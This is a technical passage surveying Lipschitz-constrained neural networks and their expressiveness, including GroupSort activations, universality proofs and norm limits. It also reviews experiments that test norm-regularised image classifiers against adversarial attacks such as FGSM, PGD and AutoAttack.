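Norm constraints unavoidably rule out steep functions, but classification has less need for them because images of different classes tend to lie far apart. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. For 95% of images, the Euclidean distance was at least 4.06 for handwritten digits and 4.58 for CIFAR-10, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance was at least 0.980 and 0.392,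 respectively. They also prove that if examples with opposite labels are more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ gives the right sign everywhere within $c/2$ of every example. With the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ distance as $c$, $c/2$ is 0.196, or 50 brightness steps. Their function scores an input by its distance to the nearest example, and they expect it to generalise poorly.

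### The absolute value

The simplest gentle function that causes trouble is $|x|$. The usual ReLU formula uses two units:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer's weight matrix is the column $(1, -1)$, and the second layer's is the row $(1, 1)$. Both have spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Dividing each by $\sqrt2$ brings both norms to 1, but the network then computes $|x|/2$ instead of $|x|$.

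No other weights in a network with one hidden layer produce a larger multiple of $|x|$. A hidden unit with input weight $w_j$ and output weight $u_j$ changes the slope of the output by $|u_j w_j|$ where it switches on or off. These changes sum to at most $\|u\|_2\|w\|_2 \le 1$, while the slope of $|x|$ changes by 2 at zero.

The original two-unit network has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its layer norms is 2 because the product allows both units to be active at once and their effects to add. Huster and colleagues discuss a tighter bound that treats the two layers together and takes the worst pattern of active units. This bound gives the correct value of 1 for $|x|$, but it can include patterns that never occur. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere, but the bound is 2 because it includes the case where both units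 are active, which no input produces.

With $\ell_\infty$ limits on the layers, adding depth does not help ReLU networks. Huster and colleagues follow the network's output along a straight line through the input space. They add the sizes of the slope changes to the absolute slopes at the two ends, and prove that the total is at most $2k$, where $k$ is the product of the layers' $\ell_\infty$ norms. For $|x|$ the total is $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$, so $k$ must be at least 2 at any depth. A zigzag with slopes $\pm1$ and $m$ turns has a total of $2m + 2$, so it needs $k \ge m + 1$. A certificate based on $k$ would divide its margin by at least $m+1$, although the zigzag's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

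They claim that the same limit holds for spectral norms because the spectral norm never exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This reason is incorrect, since a column of two ones has $\ell_\infty$ norm 1 and spectral norm 1.41. The spectral case needs a different argument.

### How gradients shrink

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) give that argument in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* by following the gradient backwards through the network. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's transposed weight matrix and by the derivatives of the activations. If none of these factors has a norm above 1, the gradient cannot grow. Since $|x|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, a network that computes it must preserve the gradient's length in every layer.

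Their theorem applies to networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, never decrease, and act on each unit separately, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh do. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

The proof starts at the last hidden layer. Let $w_i$ be the output weights and $\phi'_i$ the activations' derivatives, which lie between 0 and 1. The gradient keeps its length only if

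$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(1 - \phi_i'^2) = 0.$$

Every unit with a non-zero output weight must therefore have derivative 1 almost everywhere, so its activation only adds a constant. The last two layers then merge into one linear layer, and all the other layers merge by the same argument.

The theorem excludes exact representation, but not approximation. On a bounded interval, a deep ReLU network with spectral norms of 1 can come as close to $|x|$ as desired, with two units per hidden layer and orthogonal weight matrices:

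1. As $x$ increases, the vector of hidden values moves along a straight path. Split the path at $x = 0$ into a left half and a right half.
2. Choose the next matrix so that one unit's direction is almost perpendicular to the left half. With a suitable bias, ReLU removes that unit's small component from the left half only. This turns the left half by an angle $\delta$ and shortens it by a factor of $\cos\delta$.
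3. Repeat for $N$ layers with $\delta = 180°/N$. The two halves then point in opposite directions, and a linear output has slope 1 on the right and $-\cos^N(180°/N)$ on the left.

The left slope is −0.61 with 10 hidden layers and −0.95 with 100. ReLU is therefore inefficient under a spectral limit, whereas no depth is enough under an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

Trained classifiers show a milder form of the same loss. Anil and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz limit of 10. On the training images, the largest amplification was nearly 10 in the network with the sorting activation described below, but only about 8 in the ReLU network. Tighter limits also made more ReLU units active on most images. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active on every image and so acted linearly.

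Anil and colleagues also consider functions whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. They prove that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 computes such a function, one can set every singular value of every weight matrix to 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal layers, rather than only limiting the largest singular value, therefore doesn't reduce the network's ability to represent these functions.

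### Sorting instead of ReLU

The GroupSort activation, proposed by Anil and colleagues, divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. It is called MaxMin when each group has two units and FullSort when one group contains the whole layer. Sorting only reorders the values, so its matrix of derivatives is a permutation matrix at almost every input, which preserves the gradient's length.

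MaxMin computes $|x|$ exactly with both weight matrices at spectral norm 1:

$$x \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x, -x) \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|x|, -|x|) \;\to\; |x|.$$

The middle step puts the larger value first, and the output weights are $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The construction also works in reverse, so MaxMin and absolute value activations are equally expressive under a spectral limit. Each one folds the space of hidden values along a hyperplane.

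Anil and colleagues tested the difference on a cone, which generalises $|x|$ to many inputs. They trained networks with spectral norms of 1 to maximise the gap between the score at the origin and the average score on the unit sphere. The largest gap a 1-Lipschitz function can reach is 1, and a cone with slope 1 reaches it.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
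|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results come from trained networks, so they reflect both what a network can represent and what the optimiser finds. In principle, MaxMin and FullSort are equally expressive, because repeated pairwise sorting can sort a whole layer, but MaxMin may need many more layers. FullSort was often harder to train in the other experiments.

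### Why sorting networks are universal

A family of networks is universal for 1-Lipschitz functions if it can approximate every such function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The classical universality theorems do not settle this, because their constructions use weights with large norms. Anil and colleagues prove universality for MaxMin networks with a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result on approximating functions. The restricted version requires two properties of a family of 1-Lipschitz functions:

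- For any two functions $f$ and $g$ in the family, their pointwise maximum and minimum also belong to it.
- For any two inputs $x$ and $y$ and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between them, some function in the family takes those values at $x$ and $y$.

Let $g$ be the target function and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Fix an input $x$, and for every other input $y$ choose a function from the family that agrees with $g$ at both. Near $y$, this function is below $g + \varepsilon$. Because the set of inputs is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the minimum of the corresponding functions is below $g + \varepsilon$ everywhere. This minimum still equals $g$ at $x$, so it is above $g - \varepsilon$ near $x$. Repeating this for finitely many choices of $x$ and taking the maximum gives a function within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ everywhere.

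MaxMin networks have both properties under row-wise limits. A single linear layer can match any two permitted values. Two networks can also be combined into one that computes their maximum or minimum. The combined network stacks their first weight matrices vertically and, at each later layer, places their matrices as diagonal blocks in a larger matrix with zeros elsewhere, which leaves the norm of every row unchanged. A final MaxMin layer sorts the two outputs, and the last weights select the larger or the smaller. If one network is shallower, extra layers that leave sorted values unchanged make up the difference.

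For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, every row of every weight matrix needs a 1-norm of at most 1. For Euclidean perturbations, it is enough to limit the 2-norm of each row in the first matrix and the 1-norm of each row in later matrices. Therefore, neither constraint excludes any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the corresponding norm.

The proof fails if every layer's spectral norm is limited, because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix of spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Anil and colleagues left open whether MaxMin networks with this constraint are universal, but they found no function that these networks failed to approximate in their experiments.

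The Euclidean norm also causes difficulties for networks with several outputs, because the coordinate-wise maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions may not be 1-Lipschitz. For example, $(x, 0)$ and $(0, x)$ are both 1-Lipschitz, but their maximum moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, a distance of $\sqrt2$, as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. This does not happen in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where the universality result extends to any number of outputs. A Euclidean classifier can avoid the problem by making each class score 1-Lipschitz on its own, which gives a certified radius of half the margin.

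### Other ways to avoid the loss

An activation that both rises and falls can also preserve the gradient while acting on each unit separately. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, show that MaxMin and every piecewise linear activation with two segments unnecessarily restrict which functions a network can represent, even when it has only one input. Their N-activation has three segments, which rise, fall and rise again like the letter N.

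This may seem to contradict the universality of MaxMin, but the constraint on the weights makes the difference. Consider a function that rises from 0 to 2, falls to 1 and rises to 3, always with slope $\pm1$:

$$f(x) = \max(\min(x,\, 4 - x),\; x - 2), \qquad 0 \le x \le 5.$$

With row-wise limits, MaxMin computes $f$ exactly from three copies of $x$ with suitable signs and biases. The first weight matrix is a column of three entries $\pm1$, whose spectral norm is 1.73. With spectral limits, a MaxMin network that loses no slope folds its input repeatedly. The last fold that bends the path leaves everything on one side of its crease, so the output has its overall maximum or minimum at that crease. But $f$ turns at heights 2 and 1, while its maximum is 3 and its minimum is 0, so no sequence of folds produces it. A single N-activation reproduces $f$ up to a constant.

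ReLU itself becomes universal in a suitable residual block. For an input pair $(a, b)$, the convex potential layer described earlier, with $W = (-1, 1)$ and no bias, computes

$$(a, b) \;\to\; \big(a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a),\; b - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)\big),$$

which swaps the two values if $b > a$ and otherwise leaves them alone. This is MaxMin. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) uses this fact and proves that one family of such networks, with hidden width $d + 3$ for $d$ inputs, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Sorting three values may take more than one such step, because the derivative matrix of a step is symmetric and that of a three-way rotation is not. ReLU's failure to compute $|x|$ under layer-wise limits is therefore a property of plain sequential layers, not of ReLU in every architecture.

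### Logical OR under row-wise limits

For $\ell_\infty$ limits, changing the activation of each unit is not enough once there are two or more inputs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove this for "standard" networks, whose rows have 1-norm at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz and act on each unit separately. (This is a different group from the developers of spectral bounding.)

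The logical OR of $d$ inputs illustrates the argument. The $d+1$ examples are the zero vector, with label 0, and the $d$ unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$, with label 1. Any two examples are at $\ell_\infty$ distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has a margin of 1 and a certified radius of $1/2$ on every example.

A row with 1-norm at most 1 has to divide its weight among the inputs. If one unit has weights $w$, switching on input $i$ alone changes its output by at most $|w_i|$, so over all $i$ the changes add up to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues show that this limit carries through any number of layers. For every output of a standard network,

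$$\sum_{i=1}^d |f(e_i) - f(0)| \le 1.$$

Suppose the classifier has a margin of at least $M$ on every example. Moving from the zero vector to $e_i$ reverses the order of the two class scores, so their combined change is at least $2M$. Over all $d$ moves, the changes add up to at least $2dM$, but the inequality limits them to 1 for each score, or 2 in total. The margin is therefore at most $1/d$ and the certified radius at most $1/(2d)$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the radius limit is 0.00016, or about 4% of one brightness step. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same $1/(2d)$ limit holds for some dataset of each non-constant function of $d$ bits whose value depends only on how many bits are 1. These functions include AND, majority and parity.

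The continuous version of OR is the maximum of the inputs. It equals 0 at the zero vector and 1 at every $e_i$, but a standard network's output must change by at most $1/d$ for at least one $i$. Its error at one of those two points is therefore at least

$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{2d}.$$

The constant $1/2$ has a worst-case error of $1/2$ on inputs between 0 and 1, so a standard network with many inputs can hardly improve on it. The same bound holds for the minimum, the median and every other order statistic (the $k$-th largest input). It also applies to N-activations, since Zhang and colleagues assume only that the activation is 1-Lipschitz. By contrast, *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) cites a result that ReLU networks without norm limits can represent every piecewise linear function of $d$ inputs with depth at most $\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil$,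 which is 12 for 3,072 inputs.

The OR limit comes from constraining the row 1-norms and does not apply under spectral norm constraints. The previous section described a ReLU network with 64 inputs and spectral norm 1 in both layers. Its output rises from 0 to at least 0.5 for every unit vector. Under the row-wise constraints, the average rise could be at most $1/64$, or about 0.016.

How much this matters for images depends on how many pixels distinguish the classes. OR is difficult because a single input determines the label, and it can be any of the inputs. If 100 known pixels all become brighter by the same amount, one unit can average them and pass on the full change. The theorem shows that standard networks fail on some well-separated datasets, but a real dataset may not be close to that worst case.

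### Order statistics as a remedy

GroupSort avoids the OR limit because sorting computes order statistics directly, but MaxMin compares only two values at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with row-wise limets needs more than $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil$ layers to approximate an order statistic closely. A network with 3,072 inputs therefore needs at least 13 layers, and a depth of that order is enough.

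A MaxMin network needs depth proportional to $d$ to represent every function of $d$ bits. The proof shows that if a MaxMin network can represent such a function, it can do so with at most one non-zero weight per row, equal to 1 or −1. The network is then a logic circuit made of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with $M$ layers and one output has at most $2^{M+1} - 1$ gates, while most functions of $d$ bits need on the order of $2^d/d$ gates.

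*Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) pointed out that ordinary networks need only two layers to be universal, whereas nobody had shown that any fixed depth was enough for Lipschitz networks. The circuit argument shows that no fixed depth is enough for MaxMin networks as the number of inputs grows. However, most functions of $d$ bits are essentially random tables of labels, which no useful classifier has to represent, so the logarithmic requirement seems more relevant in practice.

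Using $\ell_\infty$-distance units instead, which compute $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$, removes the need for depth. If every entry of $w$ is $-c$ for a large $c$, and $b = -c$, the unit outputs the largest entry of $x$. Two layers of these units can exactly represent every function of $d$ bits and every order statistic.

SortNet combines these ideas. Each unit adds its own biases to its inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum whose weights have 1-norm at most 1. To avoid sorting during training, Zhang and colleagues, who propose SortNet, set the weights to $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$ for a fixed $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Training can then drop each value with probability $\rho$ and take the largest that remains. For non-negative values, the average result equals the weighted sum. For example, with values 3 and 1 and $\rho = 0.5$, the weighted sum is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.25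 \times 1 = 1.75$. The random maximum is 3 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 1.75. In experiments, SortNet certifies far more images than shallow MaxMin networks at large $\ell_\infty$ radii.

### Any decision boundary, but not any margin

A classifier only needs to order its scores correctly, so the functions that a constraint excludes may not matter. Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any decision boundary, and that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on the training loss and its temperature.

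A weak version of this claim needs no new theory, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights and biases to meet the norm limits can leave its decision boundary unchanged. But rescaling doesn't improve the robustness certificates, which may still be useless.

The stronger version also provides good certificates. For two classes, let the score be the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs are on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so it is at least as long as their two distances combined. Brau and colleagues observe that this score is also the best possible certificate, because its absolute value equals the length of the smallest perturbation that reaches the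 boundary.

Whether a network can use this depends on its architecture. If a network approximates the signed distance to within $\eta$, it assigns the right class to every input more than $\eta$ from the boundary. The universal families above can do this for any $\eta$, though the networks may need to be very large. A standard network with $\ell_\infty$ limits can classify the OR examples correctly, but with a margin of at most $1/d$.

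The loss also matters, because it determines which function training favours. *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2021) examines a loss that maximises the difference between the average scores of the two classes. The paper calls it the Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, after the formula it is based on, which gives the distance between two distributions. On "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents that are easy to separate, this loss produced overlapping scores and poor accuracy.

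Six examples on a line show why. Two positive examples are at 0 and one is at 4, while one negative example is at 3 and two are at 7. Among functions with slopes between −1 and 1, a straight line with slope −1 gives the largest difference in average scores. If the line is shifted to cross zero at 3.5, it misclassifies the examples at 3 and 4, whereas a zigzag with slopes −1, 1 and −1 classifies all six correctly.

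| 1-Lipschitz score | At 0 (positive) | At 3 (negative) | At 4 (positive) | At 7 (negative) | Difference in averages | Correct | Correct and certified at radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 4.33 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Zigzag | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3.67 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The straight line gives up the two middle examples to gain larger scores on the other four. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, can make the same choice. For a score $f$ and a label $y = \pm1$, it is

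$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-\tau y f}\right),$$

where $\tau$ scales the score. (The literature on Lipschitz networks calls $\tau$ the temperature, although in physics it would be an inverse temperature.) When $\tau$ is small, the loss is approximately $\log 2 - \tau y f/2$, so minimising it amounts to maximising the difference in averages for balanced classes. For the six examples, the best 1-Lipschitz function misclassifies the two middle ones if $\tau$ is below $\ln(3)/3$, or about 0.37, and classifies all six correctly if $\tau$ is above it. Once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.51, the zigzag is optimal.

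This effect doesn't show in an unconstrained network, which can increase its scores until any $\tau$ is large enough. A norm constraint prevents this increase, so a default $\tau$ can produce errors that look like a lack of expressiveness.

But part of the trade-off comes from the data, not the loss. No classifier can label all six examples correctly and also keep its prediction at 0 stable over a radius of 3 or more, because a negative example lies exactly 3 away. This conflict would remain without any norm constraint. The choice of $\tau$ only determines whether training favours correct labels or a larger stable radius.

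Serrurier and colleagues address this by adding $\lambda$ times a hinge loss, which penalises each example whose score has the wrong sign or falls short of a chosen margin. On the two moons, the combined loss separated the classes almost perfectly. They also state a proposition that, for a Lipschitz limit of 1, the optimal function has no hinge error if the classes are balanced and examples from different classes are always more than twice the margin apart. They state it for every $\lambda \ge 0$, which cannot be right, because $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the original loss, which fails. For the six examples with a margin of 0.5, the zigzag becomes optimal only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. A large enough $\lambda$ exists for any finite training set with two balanced classes at least twice the margin apart, but its value depends on the data.

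### The size needed for a smooth fit

Even with a universal architecture and a suitable loss, a smooth fit may need many more parameters than a rough one. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound of this kind in 2021. For $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each and a network with $p$ parameters, fitting the training labels more closely than their noise allows requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about

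$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The scale assumes inputs of length about 1 and labels of size about 1. Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about $nd$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 10 million parameters would need a constant of at least about 3.9, before the hidden factors.

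The proof relies on the fact that smooth functions vary little over high-dimensional data. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ usually stays within about $L/\sqrt d$ of its average. The probability that one such fixed function fits random noise in $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

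The memorising network from the previous section happens to match this count, since it fits 64 examples with 64 inputs each and its hidden layer has $64 \times 64 = nd$ weights. (Its inputs are unit vectors, which do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the match is only suggestive.)

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Noisy labels.** The labels must contain some randomness that the inputs do not explain, and the network must fit part of it. A constrained classifier that leaves its mislabelled training images misclassified is outside the theorem.
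- **High-dimensional inputs.** The inputs must come from a distribution, or a mixture of not too many distributions, on which every smooth function is nearly constant. Natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so a smaller effective dimension should probably replace $d$.
- **Moderate weights.** The weights must not be astronomically large, since otherwise a single parameter could encode a whole table of labels in its digits.

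The bound concerns the network's true Lipschitz constant, so it applies with or without layer-wise limits and does not depend on the activation. A network whose layer norms multiply to 1 has a true constant of at most 1, so it needs at least as many parameters as the bound gives to fit noisy labels, and may need more if its activation is inefficient.

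## Experiments that attack norm-regularised networks

Researchers test a norm constraint by training a classifier with it, attacking the test images and counting how many the classifier still labels correctly. The result depends heavily on the attack. Norm constraints looked useful against the simple attacks of 2017. Against stronger attacks, regularising the norms of an ordinarily trained network has done little, but adding a spectral-norm limit to adversarial training has raised accuracy by several percentage points.

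### Parseval networks and a single-step attack

Cisse and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The plain version used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout. Another version kept its weight matrices close to orthogonal, and the full Parseval version also replaced the sums in residual blocks with weighted averages. They trained each version once on clean images and once with adversarial training, in which a single-step attack perturbed half of every batch.

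They tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method and measured the size of a perturbation $\delta$ by the signal-to-noise ratio, $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. At 40, the perturbation's norm is a hundredth of the image's, and at 33 it is about a forty-fifth. For an image of norm 28 with pixel values between 0 and 1, these attacks change every coordinate by about 1.3 and 2.9 brightness steps of 1/255. The percentages of correctly classified images were as follows.

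| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 | CIFAR-100, clean | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Orthogonality only | 95.82 | 78.79 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| Full Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Plain, adversarial training | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| Full Parseval, adversarial training | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

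The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40, where the full Parseval network scored 55.41% and the plain one 44.62%. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33, the gain was less than 2 points, while adversarial training lifted the plain network from 67.21% to 84.87%. Clean accuracy did not fall on either dataset.

At a ratio of 33, orthogonality alone did worse than no constraint. With ordinary sums, residual blocks can still double a change in their input, so the network's overall bound stays large. That explains why orthogonality alone might not help, but not why it made results worse.

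Cisse and colleagues describe the combination of Parseval and adversarial training as effective against large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, however, it only matched adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 33, it scored 12 points lower than adversarial training alone and slightly lower than the Parseval network without adversarial training.

### Why one step overstates robustness

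A single-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image, which describes how the loss changes near that image. Suppose that moving an image a distance $t$ along the attack's direction changes its margin to $2|t - 0.4| - 0.3$, and that the attack may go as far as $t = 1$. The margin starts at 0.5 and at first falls as $t$ increases. A single step goes straight to $t = 1$, where the margin is 0.9, so the prediction looks safer than before the attack. An attack that takes steps of 0.2 reaches $t = 0.4$, where the margin is −0.3 and the prediction is wrong.

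Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in this second way. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step takes it past the size limit.

Training against a single-step attack can even teach a network to defeat only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the same wide residual architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 against single-step perturbations of up to 8/255 per coordinate, classified 84.89% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.58% when training and test perturbations were both limited to 4/255, and 74.72% when both were limited to 2/255. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness to perturbations of about the sizes that Cisse and colleagues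 tested, but their figure of 84.87% is probably too high.

Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting*, also tested Parseval training on this architecture with ten-step PGD. The table below shows the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and its column headings give the perturbation limit per coordinate.

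| Network | Clean | One step, 0.01 | Ten steps, 0.01 | One step, 0.03 | Ten steps, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 92.22 | 47.18 | 21.25 | 20.04 | 2.03 |
| Orthogonality only | 92.86 | 45.25 | 12.78 | 21.60 | 0.55 |
| Full Parseval | 91.33 | 42.73 | 27.90 | 14.19 | 1.01 |

The single-step attack also produces the wrong ranking. At 0.01, the full Parseval network is the least accurate of the three under one step but the most accurate under ten, nearly 7 points ahead of weight decay. At 0.03, ten steps reduce every network's accuracy to almost zero. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Parseval training, since this full Parseval network was 5 points less accurate on clean images than the original one.

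### Adding spectral normalisation to adversarial training

Adversarial training tends to overfit. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) adversarially trained an AlexNet-style network that then resisted a multi-step attack on 99% of its training images but only 50% of its test images. With ordinary training and no attack, accuracy was 100% and 79%. They therefore used spectral normalisation to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy under attack.

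Their theory extends a margin bound on test error to attacked images. For a network with $K$ layers of width $H$, trained on $N$ images of length at most $B$, the error under a single-step Euclidean attack of size $\epsilon$ exceeds the share of attacked training images with margin below $\gamma$ by at most a term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2 K^2 H \ln(KH)\,\Phi}{\gamma^2 N}},$$

leaving out a smaller term for the confidence level. The norms enter through

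$$\Phi = \left[P\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{\kappa} P S\right)\right]^2 \sum_i \frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

Here $P$ is the product of all the spectral norms, and $S$ is the sum of the products of the first $k$ norms for $k = 1, \dots, K$. The constant $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the length of the loss gradient near the data.

The proof adds random noise to the weights and shows that the attacked margins change very little. The attack follows the network's gradient, so changing the weights also changes the attack, which adds the factor with $\epsilon/\kappa$. The attack rescales the gradient to length $\epsilon$, so if the gradient is very short, a tiny change in the weights can give the perturbation a new direction.

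The attack makes the bound far more sensitive to the norms. For five layers, raising every spectral norm from 1 to 2 multiplies $\Phi$ by 1,024 without an attack and by about 155 million with $\epsilon/\kappa = 10$. But the bound is no more useful numerically than the earlier ones. Even without an attack, the complexity term is about 3,500 before constants for five orthogonal layers of width 512, 50,000 images of length up to 49 and $\gamma = 1$. The bound also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and a confident classifier can violate the condition on $\kappa$ because its loss gradient is close to zero.

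Farnia and colleagues estimated each layer's norm by power iteration on the true convolution and rescaled the layer only if its norm exceeded a limit $\beta$. They chose $\beta$ from four to six values using 500 validation images. They trained with three attacks: a single gradient step, 15 projected steps, and a variant that penalises the squared length of the perturbation instead of capping it. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under the 15-step attack, in percent.

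| Network and attack norm | No limit: training | No limit: test | Spectral limit: training | Spectral limit: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, $\ell_2$ | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| AlexNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
| ResNet, $\ell_2$ | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| Inception, $\ell_2$ | 99 | 53 | 100 | 58 |
| Two-layer perceptron, $\ell_2$ | 93 | 35 | 66 | 48 |

For AlexNet under the $\ell_2$ attack, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 49 points to 30, because test accuracy rose by 12 points and training accuracy fell. The ResNet and Inception networks still fitted their attacked training images perfectly, and their gaps fell by only 4 or 5 points.

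Test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method, and stayed the same to two decimal places in the other 11. It never fell, but the validation step allowed for no limit, so a harmful limit was unlikely to be selected.

Other regularisers also provide much of the improvement. For AlexNet under the 15-step $\ell_2$ attack, validation accuracy was 48% without regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the spectral limit, a gain of 5 points over weight decay.

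Validation accuracy depended on normalising the convolutions themselves. When Farnia and colleagues normalised the reshaped kernels instead, as Miyato and colleagues do, accuracy was only 55%. The reshaped kernels had the intended norm of 1.6, but the true norms of the two convolutions were 7.72 and 7.45.

### Evidence against small layer norms

Liang and Huang tested whether norm regularisers help without adversarial training. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, capped singular values, or norm decay, using four strengths of each regulariser, and attacked all the networks with AutoAttack. Accuracy was essentially zero for every network at 4/255 and 8/255 per coordinate, so they compared them at 1/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack for each regulariser at its strongest setting, and the last column gives the best of all 16 settings.

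| Network | None | Weight decay | Singular values capped at 0.5 | 1-norm decay | $\ell_\infty$ decay | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

At its strongest setting, every regulariser reduced robustness on every architecture. Milder settings gave mixed results. Of the 64 regularised networks, 22 were more robust than the unregularised version and 42 were less. The best result was a ResNet-18 with singular values capped at 1.5, which gained 6.2 points under attack and 1 point on clean images. Choosing the best of 16 settings on the test set exaggerates such gains, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell small differences from chance. The losses at the strongest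 settings are too consistent to attribute to selection or chance.

Liang and Huang then measured the $\ell_\infty$ norms of layers in networks produced by three kinds of adversarial training. These norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks, especially for ResNet and SENet, although the adversarially trained networks were far more robust.

They also attacked a published network with BCOP's orthogonal convolutions and a sorting activation. At 8/255, it classified 8.4% of images correctly, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Its clean accuracy was only 72.2%. They take this as further evidence against norm control, but the test was hard for a network with Euclidean limits because the perturbations could have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. The strict constraint preserved some accuracy under attack, while the milder regularisers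 preserved almost none, though the activation may be partly responsible. The strict constraint also lowered clean accuracy substantially, whereas the milder regularisers often improved it.

### Norms can change while the function stays the same

A regulariser can reduce a network's norms without changing how the network responds to an attack, most simply by shrinking all the scores. Farnia and colleagues found larger margins relative to the norms after spectral normalisation, so shrinking the scores cannot account for their results. Shrinking could explain why a regulariser has no effect, but not the losses that Liang and Huang observed.

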